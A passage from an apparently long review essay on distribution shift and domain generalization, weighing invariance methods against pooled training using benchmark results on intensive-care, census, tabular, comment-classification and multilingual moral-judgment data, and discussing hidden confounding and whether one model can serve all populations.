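The study also measured how much accuracy was lost in choosing a checkpoint from each training run. Source validation often missed the checkpoint that would have done best on the target. The ten best combinations that changed the objective, initialization and structure together gained 2.3 points on new datasets with source validation and 4.3 with oracle selection. On new positions, they gained 2.0 and 7.6 points. Source validation therefore recovered only 53% and 26% of the possible gain. Some of the missing gain is luck, since the checkpoint that scores best out of a hundred on a test set will look better than it is. Still, better selection rules could plausibly raise accuracy as much as better objectives.

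### Gains when a shortcut reverses

Defenders of special methods can argue that most of these tests are too mild. Invariance methods are meant to keep a model from relying on a strong shortcut that fails in the target population, so pooled training should be hard to beat when there is no such shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a misleading feature to the intensive care records. The feature agreed with the patient's outcome 100%, 90% and 80% of the time in the three training regions, but only 10% of the time in the South. They chose settings using either the training regions or a separate group of hospitals where the feature agreed with the outcome half the time. The table shows the AUC in the South.

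| | Settings chosen on training regions | Settings chosen on separate hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| MLDG | 0.350 | 0.690 |
| IRM | 0.347 | 0.733 |
| IGA (aligns gradients) | 0.400 | 0.683 |
| Pooled training without the feature | 0.879 | 0.871 |

Special methods beat pooled training, so the reply has some support. But an AUC of 0.400 is worse than guessing, and every method scored far below a model trained without the feature. Choosing the settings on separate hospitals improved pooled training by 0.373, about four times the largest gain from changing the method. The advantage of special methods shrank or vanished when the feature was a weaker clue in the training regions.

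A more realistic version used sex as the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues removed patients from the data so that 60% to 80% of the remaining men in each training region had died, compared with 5% to 15% of the women, and roughly reversed the pattern in the South. Pooled training had an AUC of 0.766 there and the best special method had 0.782, a difference within the variation between repetitions. No method both improved accuracy and narrowed the gaps between men and women. Adding each patient's sex to the models' inputs lowered the AUC of pooled training to 0.652, because it made the shortcut easier to use.

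### Benchmarks that cannot reward invariance

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the standard comparisons were very unlikely to produce a different result. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the source data are also more accurate on the target, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If the shortcuts that raise source accuracy lowered target accuracy, one would expect models that are more accurate on the source to be less accurate on the target.

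In Colored MNIST, the colour network does better than the shape network on the usual sources and much worse in the target, so the benchmark can reward a method that ignores colour. If colour also agreed with the label 80% of the time in the target, the colour network would do better there too, and a method that correctly identified colour as unstable would lose accuracy by ignoring it. Salaudeen and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

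Their audit found that most of the leading datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line. The datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The researchers recommend against averaging over datasets, since many uninformative ones can hide a few informative ones. Their final version also suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change which clues go with which outcomes.

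An average within one dataset can hide the same thing. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. These groups sometimes made up more than half of the test set. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a case in which chest X-ray models that were better overall were worse for patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or disease of the lining of the lungs. A search for unfavourable examples will always find some, so the strength of the evidence depends on how large the groups are and what their members have in common.

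This criticism weakens the evidence against special methods without showing that they work better than pooled training. If pooled training wins on a benchmark with no harmful shortcut, we still don't know which approach would win where one exists. The intensive care experiments include a harmful shortcut by design, and the special methods removed little of its effect. The misspecified benchmarks may also be realistic. If shortcuts usually still help prediction in a new country, though less than before, pooled training is a sensible default, and the important question is how to recognize the exceptions.

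### Unequal tuning

Benchmarks that compare many methods can run only a short search for settings. DomainBed allowed 20 random trials, the clinical study 10, and MMDG-Bench 10 plus the default settings. Dong and colleagues argue that this limit affects all methods equally, so it cannot explain why special methods gain so little.

Giving every method the same number of tuning trials probably favors pooled training, because most special methods have at least one more setting to tune, such as the weight of a penalty. Suppose pooled training works well when its learning rate is in the best fifth of the range, and another method also needs its penalty weight to be in the best fifth. With ten random trials, the chance of finding a good setting is 89% for pooled training but only 34% for the other method. With 20 trials, the chances are 99% and 56%. Using the original paper's default for the extra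 setting reduces this disadvantage if the default suits the new data.

Even so, tuning can't explain everything, because no method in DomainBed led by more than a point even under oracle selection, which let each method's trials be compared using target data. A developer without target data also has to do the same search with less information than the benchmark's designers had. If a method needs an unusually good penalty weight and comes with no way to find it, that is a weakness of the method as well as the test.

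### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use real populations where a model trained on the target population clearly outperforms pooled training, so that special methods have a loss to recover. It should also show that some clue in the source data becomes misleading in the target, since special methods are supposed to help in that case. The data on Southern intensive care patients don't meet the first condition, and many standard image collections probably don't meet the second.

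For a fair comparison, researchers would have to settle on the methods, how to search for settings and how to select a model before looking at any target data. Every method should start from the same pretrained network and get enough trials for the number of settings it has. The comparison should also include ERM++ and similar improvements to pooled training. Otherwise, researchers may credit a special method with gains that come from weight averaging or a better training schedule.

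When comparing a method with pooled training, the number of held-out populations matters more than the number of networks trained. If a method's advantage varied from country to country with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of its average advantage over six countries would be about 2 points, so only an advantage of about 4 points or more could be distinguished from chance. Retraining on the same six countries with new random seeds would not reduce this uncertainty. Detecting an advantage of 2 points would take about 25 countries, and 1 point about 100. Most of the differences between methods in these benchmarks are below 2 points, and few datasets cover 25 countries.

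If a team could spend the same money on either developing a special method or surveying one more country, a fair experiment should also compare the special method on the existing countries with pooled training on the larger set. MMDG-Bench comes closest to making this comparison, and there adding sources worked better than using a special method.

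## Can one model be right for every population?

Adding source countries does not help when two populations need different answers to the same record. Suppose a record has label 1 with probability 0.7 in one population and 0.3 in another. A model whose only input is the record has to treat both populations alike. If it answers 1, it is right 70% of the time in the first population and 30% in the second. If it answers 0, the figures swap. If it chooses at random, answering 1 with probability r, its accuracy is 0.3 + 0.4r in the first population and 0.7 − 0.4r in the second. These sum to 1, so the lower one is at most 50%, whereas two separate models would each be right 70% of the time.

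As in the malaria example, the best yes-or-no answer can stay the same when P(Y|X) changes. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6, the best answer would be 1 in both populations. A single model that outputs a probability would still have to compromise between the two populations, but this often increases the error only slightly. In the first example, an output of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 in each population, compared with 0.21 if each population had its own model.

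The overall loss of accuracy also depends on how many records are affected. If 10% of records have a probability of 0.7 in the first population and 0.3 in the second, and the rest have the same probability in both, a model fitted to the first population loses 4 points of accuracy in the second. Splitting a small dataset to train two models could easily reduce accuracy by more than that.

### Moving models between US states

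Conflicts of this kind should be most common in tabular data, because a row of facts about a person leaves out much of what determines the outcome. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested 22 algorithms on census and traffic data from different places. To find out why accuracy fell from one place to another, they compared error on the kinds of records common in both. A difference in error on those records points to a change in P(Y|X), and the rest of the drop comes from a change in which records are common.

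| Prediction task | Change | Drop in accuracy | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
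| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% |

Liu and colleagues chose these examples to show a range, and created the last one by resampling people of different ages. They also examined 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of these pairs (their introduction gives 80%), they attribute more than half of the loss to changes in P(Y|X). Because this sample includes only pairs with large losses, it doesn't show how often P(Y|X) changes between two places picked at random.

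The move from California to Puerto Rico is an example of such a change. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the two places differed most for people with college degrees who work in management, business or education. The same degree and job evidently go with different pay in the two economies, and collecting more data from California would not reveal this.

Differences between demographic groups were much smaller. Liu and colleagues took five datasets that researchers often use to study fairness, trained a model on the largest group defined by race and sex (white men, for example) and tested it on the smallest (non-white women). They measured relative regret:

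relative regret = (error of the source model in the target) / (lowest achievable error in the target) − 1

It was small in all five, so one model could serve both groups almost as well as a model trained for the smaller one.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, reached a different conclusion about the causes of such losses. They compared 19 methods on 15 tasks chosen because accuracy changed significantly between domains. Across tasks and models, the loss was correlated with the change in label frequencies (coefficient about 0.7) but had no clear relation to the measured change in P(Y|X). The best ordinary tree-based model lost 34.5 points when it predicted pupils' answers at new schools, 6.3 when it predicted deaths in intensive care for patients with a different type of insurance, and 4.5 when it predicted diabetes in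 people of a different race. Losses were only 1.3 to 2.6 points on the three tasks with a change of US region.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gardner and colleagues count any change in P(Y) as label shift, including changes that Liu and colleagues would attribute to P(Y|X). If two places have the same distribution of records but different rates of the outcome, P(Y|X) must differ between them. A change in label frequencies can also lower accuracy without making the model worse for its purpose. For example, always predicting the same label is right 80% of the time where 80% of people have that label, but only half the time where the labels are evenly split. Separating these effects would require knowing the accuracy of a model trained in the target population, as in the formula for relative regret.

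Neither study found a training method that removes the losses. In TableShift, robust methods narrowed the gap mainly by doing worse in the source population. The revised version of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, by Liu and colleagues, reports that robust algorithms did no better than ordinary ones.

### Predicting from causes alone

Invariance methods often assume that the relation between an outcome and its causes stays the same in new populations. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks, most of them from TableShift. They sorted the features by their causal relation to the outcome with the help of published research and a medical practitioner, instead of relying on an algorithm to find the causes.

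In the diabetes task, for example, they classed education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causes. They put obesity, diet and exercise in a wider group of "arguably causal" features, because people with diabetes often change their habits. High blood pressure and heart disease, which diabetes makes more likely, counted as effects.

On all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only causes of the outcome, both in the source population and in the new one. Their accuracy also fell no more than that of the cause-only models when the population changed. Giving models effects of the outcome as well as its causes improved accuracy in new populations. IRM and V-REx did about as well as ordinary models restricted to causal or arguably causal features.

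This is consistent with the theory. A predictor based on causes has the best worst-case error if the data include every direct cause, the process producing the outcome stays the same, and the other variables may change by any amount. Nastl and Hardt argue that real tabular data rarely meet these conditions. They show with synthetic data that predictors based on causes perform best only after a large shift.

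Their strictest set of causes was also very small, with only 5 of the 7,491 features in the two intensive care tasks, so part of its disadvantage must come from discarding useful information. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) used the same groups of features on eight TableShift tasks. These are the average accuracies of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

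| Features | Source population | New population |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Causes and arguable causes | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the features that are arguably causes. The remaining features add 0.3 points of accuracy in the new population, but with a simple neural network they lower accuracy by 0.5 points. These results are good evidence against keeping only the features that are certain to be causes, but much weaker evidence on whether features with no causal role help.

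In a reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) question Nastl and Hardt's choice of causal features. On three of the tasks, many of the features classed as causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, such as place of birth and race in the income task. For many of the other features, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were misclassified or unmeasured variables disturb the relations. Either way, Nastl and Hardt's experiment did not test the case where the causal relations are stable and the others are not.

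They constructed such a case:

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise with variance 1

Here x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. The model with all the features did better when s was also 1 in the test, but the model with only x did better when s was −1. If x and r are independent and b · r has variance v, the mean squared error is 1 + (1 − s)²v with all the features and 1 + s²v with x alone. Using all the features is better as long as s is above 0.5, so the non-causal relation has to lose more than half its strength before dropping those features helps. This fits the finding by Nastl and Hardt, since moderate shifts are common and reversals are probably rare.

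Two papers from 2026 take a middle position. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* concludes that no fixed set of features is best for every kind of shift, and chooses a set for each population from its unlabelled records. *CAFE* uses estimated causal relations to guide how it builds new features, without excluding the rest. When its models moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 data to 2018 data, they kept 91% to 95% of their performance. A rival method that builds features from correlations did worse than the original features in two of these three tests. Causal knowledge may therefore be more useful for guiding the construction of features than for deciding which ones to exclude.

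### When an unrecorded cause reverses the trend

Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounding explains why pooled training with all the features is so hard to beat. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that affects both the record and the outcome. If Z is such a variable, then, as Prashant, Khatami and colleagues note in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*:

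P(Y|X) = Σ P(Z = z|X) · P(Y|X, Z = z), summed over the values z

In the malaria example, Z is whether a child is infected. P(Y|X, Z) is the same everywhere, but P(Y|X) rises with the share of infected children. The best yes-or-no answer changes only when P(Y|X) passes 50%, which requires more than three quarters of the children with a given record to be infected.

A hidden confounder can also reverse a trend. In an invented example, a health agency predicts children's haemoglobin from the number of iron tablets they take each month. Within every country, each extra tablet is associated with 1 gram per litre more haemoglobin. But countries with more malaria hand out more tablets, and malaria lowers haemoglobin.

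| Malaria | Average tablets per month | Average haemoglobin |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 5 | 120 g/L |
| Moderate | 10 | 115 g/L |
| Common | 15 | 110 g/L |

If the number of tablets has a standard deviation of 2 within each country, a straight line fitted to the pooled data falls by about 0.6 g/L per tablet, so it ranks children within any one country in the wrong order. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. No rule based on the number of tablets alone can be right in all three countries. But a model that also knows the country's average number of tablets can use the rule "tablets + 125 − 2 × average", which is right on average in all three. The rule would also hold in a fourth country if malaria and tablets were related in the same way there.

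Reddy and colleagues ran a simulation with this structure. Linear regression, IRM, V-REx and Group DRO all learned the reversed trend. Adding summary statistics of each population's records, such as the mean and quantiles, recovered the right direction. Adding a recorded variable related to the hidden one improved predictions further. This suggests why non-causal features can help. A feature that does not affect haemoglobin, such as whether a household owns a mosquito net, may still indicate how much malaria there is.

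Their mathematical argument is less convincing. They conclude that under hidden confounding, the information that predictions carry about the outcome equals the information that the features carry within single populations, minus what the classifier fails to use. This can't be true in general. For example, the legally required amount of iron in flour may be the same for everyone in a country, and so reveal nothing about differences within it. The formula would then give this feature no value, even though it may help to predict haemoglobin across countries.

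The evidence from real data is also indirect. Reddy and colleagues report that all the distributions they measured differ between populations. Hidden confounding would produce these differences, but other causes could too. They used GPT-4o to suggest possible hidden variables. For food stamps, the suggestion was state economic policies, which could affect both a household's income and whether it receives help. That is plausible, but they did not measure these policies or show that including them removes the shift.

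### Comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria

A developer could in principle record facts such as wages and malaria, but people in different countries may judge language differently even when they have the same facts. For *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 9,600 comments from popular YouTube channels, 3,200 each from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three annotators from each country labelled that country's comments. They first decided whether a comment refers to gender and, if it does, whether its stance is negative, positive or neutral.

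Koch and colleagues then trained a small classifier called SetFit in three ways. They also gave general-purpose language models the definitions but no training examples. The table shows macro-F1, which averages the scores for each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Model | Refers to gender | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| SetFit, trained on the same country | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| SetFit, trained on all three countries | 0.83 | 0.67 |
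| SetFit, trained on the other two countries | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| gpt-5.4, no training examples | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| gpt-5-nano, no training examples | 0.81 | 0.56 |

Leaving out the target country lowered the stance score by 0.23 compared with training on that country alone. A shortage of data can't explain the drop, because the models for a held-out country trained on 6,400 comments, while the within-country models trained on about 2,560 after a fifth were set aside for testing.

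A single classifier trained on all three countries came within 0.03 of the separate ones, which is evidence against the idea that people in the three countries judge the same comments differently. A larger language classifier, XLM-R, did slightly better when trained on all three countries (0.61) than on one (0.58). One model can evidently serve all three countries if it is trained on data from all three. It may do so partly by recognizing where a comment comes from, since a comment in Hindi is probably Indian and one in Swahili is probably Kenyan.

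Much of the loss for a held-out country could therefore come from unfamiliar words. About half of the Kenyan comments contain Swahili, and a model trained on Indian and Nigerian comments would have had little chance to learn it from them. The mix of labels also differs, with 52% of comments with an agreed stance being neutral in Kenya and 18% in Nigeria. No comment had annotators from more than one country, so the data can't separate these explanations from differences in judgment.

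The annotation may also hide some disagreement, because annotators followed shared rules, such as counting benevolent sexism as negative, rather than just recording their own reactions. They still disagreed often in Nigeria, where agreement on stance was 0.49 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.83 in India. Some saw phrases such as "man must hustle" as a description and others as a stereotype. The benchmark leaves out 306 Nigerian comments, about a fifth of those that refer to gender, because no two annotators agreed on their stance. With only three annotators per country, we can't tell whether Nigerians in general disagree more or only these annotators did.

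Without any labels from these countries, gpt-5.4 did much better on stance than SetFit did on a held-out country. It had apparently learned from broad pretraining much of what the small classifier needed local examples to learn. But its advantage may be smaller in normal use, because Koch and colleagues selected many of the comments by keyword. On a random sample, gpt-5.4 scored 0.53 on stance, while the pooled SetFit model scored 0.64. The researchers tried only one prompt for each language model, so a better prompt might narrow that gap.

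### Moral judgments in six languages

Language models also match people's moral judgments better in some languages than in others. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, asked 13 open-weight models whether actions in moral dilemmas were permissible. One of their datasets, UniMoral, has labels from speakers of each language. The models' average F1 score on it was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

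These scores do not show that the models apply English-speaking norms everywhere. If the two answers are equally common, a model that gives the same answer to every dilemma scores about 0.33, so the result for Hindi suggests a more basic problem than a failure to reflect Indian values. The models may be worse at processing Hindi. On a translated dataset with labels from Chinese annotators, prompts in Chinese had no advantage. Prompts in Russian scored highest, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

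Farid and colleagues also examined the reasons that one of the best models, Qwen-3.5-27B, gave for its judgments. Another language model sorted these reasons by ethical theory. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was most common. Across the models, the moral values that predicted a judgment matched those measured in the corresponding human communities only sparsely and inconsistently. Changing the language therefore changes a model's answers but doesn't reliably make them more like the answers of people who speak that language.

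Describing the population in the prompt can bring a model's answers closer to that population's, as in the survey experiments by Wu and colleagues, but the model then needs the population as an input.

### Facts and norms

Whether one model can be right for every population depends largely on what the label stands for.

| What the label records | Example | Why the same record can have two labels | What would remove the conflict |
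|---|---|---|---|
| A fact visible in the record | What a person in a video is doing | Annotators interpret the categories differently | Clearer categories |
| A fact that depends on something unrecorded | Whether a child is anaemic | Malaria is more common in one country | Recording the missing variable |
| A judgment | Whether a comment demeans women | People have different standards | Specifying whose judgment counts |

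Zeng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both expect P(Y|X) to change little for images, because a picture usually contains what people need to label it. Where it does change, unclear categories may be the cause. Vaseqi and Clark (2026), in *Ego4OOD*, studied videos from wearable cameras in eight locations, including India, Italy, Japan and Saudi Arabia. An earlier benchmark, Argo1M, used 60 overlapping verbs as labels. It labelled one clip of somebody tearing a sachet as "tear" and another as "open".

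When Vaseqi and Clark grouped the actions into nine clearer categories, such as food preparation and gardening, methods that had reached 24.9% accuracy on Argo1M reached 55.7%. Clearer categories account for only part of this gain, because telling gardening from cooking is also an easier task. Still, some apparent conflicts between places are really inconsistencies in labelling, which a developer can fix. India remained the most visually distinct location because its kitchens look different, but this is covariate shift, which one model could in principle handle.

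A model can transfer poorly to a new population even when its label has agreed criteria. In *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech*, Kakouros and Myllylä (2026) trained classifiers on recordings of Finnish, French and Slovak children, some of whom had an autism diagnosis. When the classifiers were trained and tested on the same language, accuracy was 84% for Finnish, 68% for French and 63% for Slovak. When the test language was left out of training, accuracy fell to 68%, 28% and 56%.

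This is weak evidence about language, though. Labeling every utterance autistic would be right for 84% of the Finnish utterances, 57% of the French and 56% of the Slovak. There were only twelve Finnish and nine French speakers. The autistic children in those two groups spoke in therapy sessions, while the others spoke in discussions arranged for the study. Differences between the settings could easily outweigh differences between the languages.

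When people disagree about norms, there may be no further fact to measure. Two people can agree about what a comment says, who wrote it and why, and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. A developer can turn this into a factual question by asking what most people in a given country would say, but then the model needs the country as an input. The alternative is to apply one standard everywhere, as GENDIS does in its annotation rules. This requires deciding whose norms should count, and an accuracy score can't justify that decision.

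### What populations share

The conflicts don't rule out a mostly shared model. In the income data, Liu and colleagues found the largest changes in particular education levels and occupations, so a model from California may still be useful for many people in Puerto Rico outside those groups. In TableShift, models that were more accurate in the source population were generally more accurate in the new one too (correlation 0.81). Even in held-out countries, the GENDIS classifiers had a stance score of 0.47, well above the roughly 0.2 a classifier would get by always answering "negative", so some of what they learned carried over.

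Sharing also makes better use of scarce data. Suppose that separate models would each be 4 points more accurate than a shared one if data were unlimited. With only a few hundred records per country, each separate model might lose more than 4 points to sampling error, and the shared model would be the better choice until more data arrived. A developer can also share most of a model and let only the final step vary by country. Some concept shift is therefore not enough to justify separate models. A developer has to compare the accuracy a shared model loses to the shift with the accuracy separate models would lose by each having less data.

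### A test at equal sample size

Researchers could measure that disadvantage by training three models on the same number of records and testing them all on the same country. The design below would use the GENDIS data, with Kenya as the test country.

| Model | Indian comments | Kenyan comments | Nigerian comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-country | 0 | 2,560 | 0 |
| Pooled | 853 | 853 | 853 |
| Held-out | 1,280 | 0 | 1,280 |

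If all three models did equally well, Kenyan data would have no special value, and one model trained elsewhere would be enough. If only the held-out model did badly, one model could serve all three countries but would need examples from each. If the pooled model also did badly, the reason could be that it had too few Kenyan comments or that the other countries' labels conflicted with the Kenyan ones.

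Repeating the experiment with more data would help to distinguish a data shortage from a conflict between countries, since only the shortage matters less as the dataset grows. Another control would be to give the pooled model the country as an input. If this closed the remaining gap, similar comments would probably need different answers in different countries. If it didn't, the model might be too small to learn all three countries' languages at once.

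Koch and colleagues ran all three kinds of training, but their pooled model was trained on three times as many comments as each within-country model. About 3,500 of the comments are in English, and testing only on those would partly separate differences in language from differences in judgment, because it would remove most of the unfamiliar vocabulary, though not local slang.

The most direct way to test whether norms differ between countries would be to have people in every country label the same comments, with at least two independent panels per country. If two Kenyan panels disagreed with each other as often as they disagreed with an Indian panel, differing norms would not be a reason to train a separate model for Kenya.
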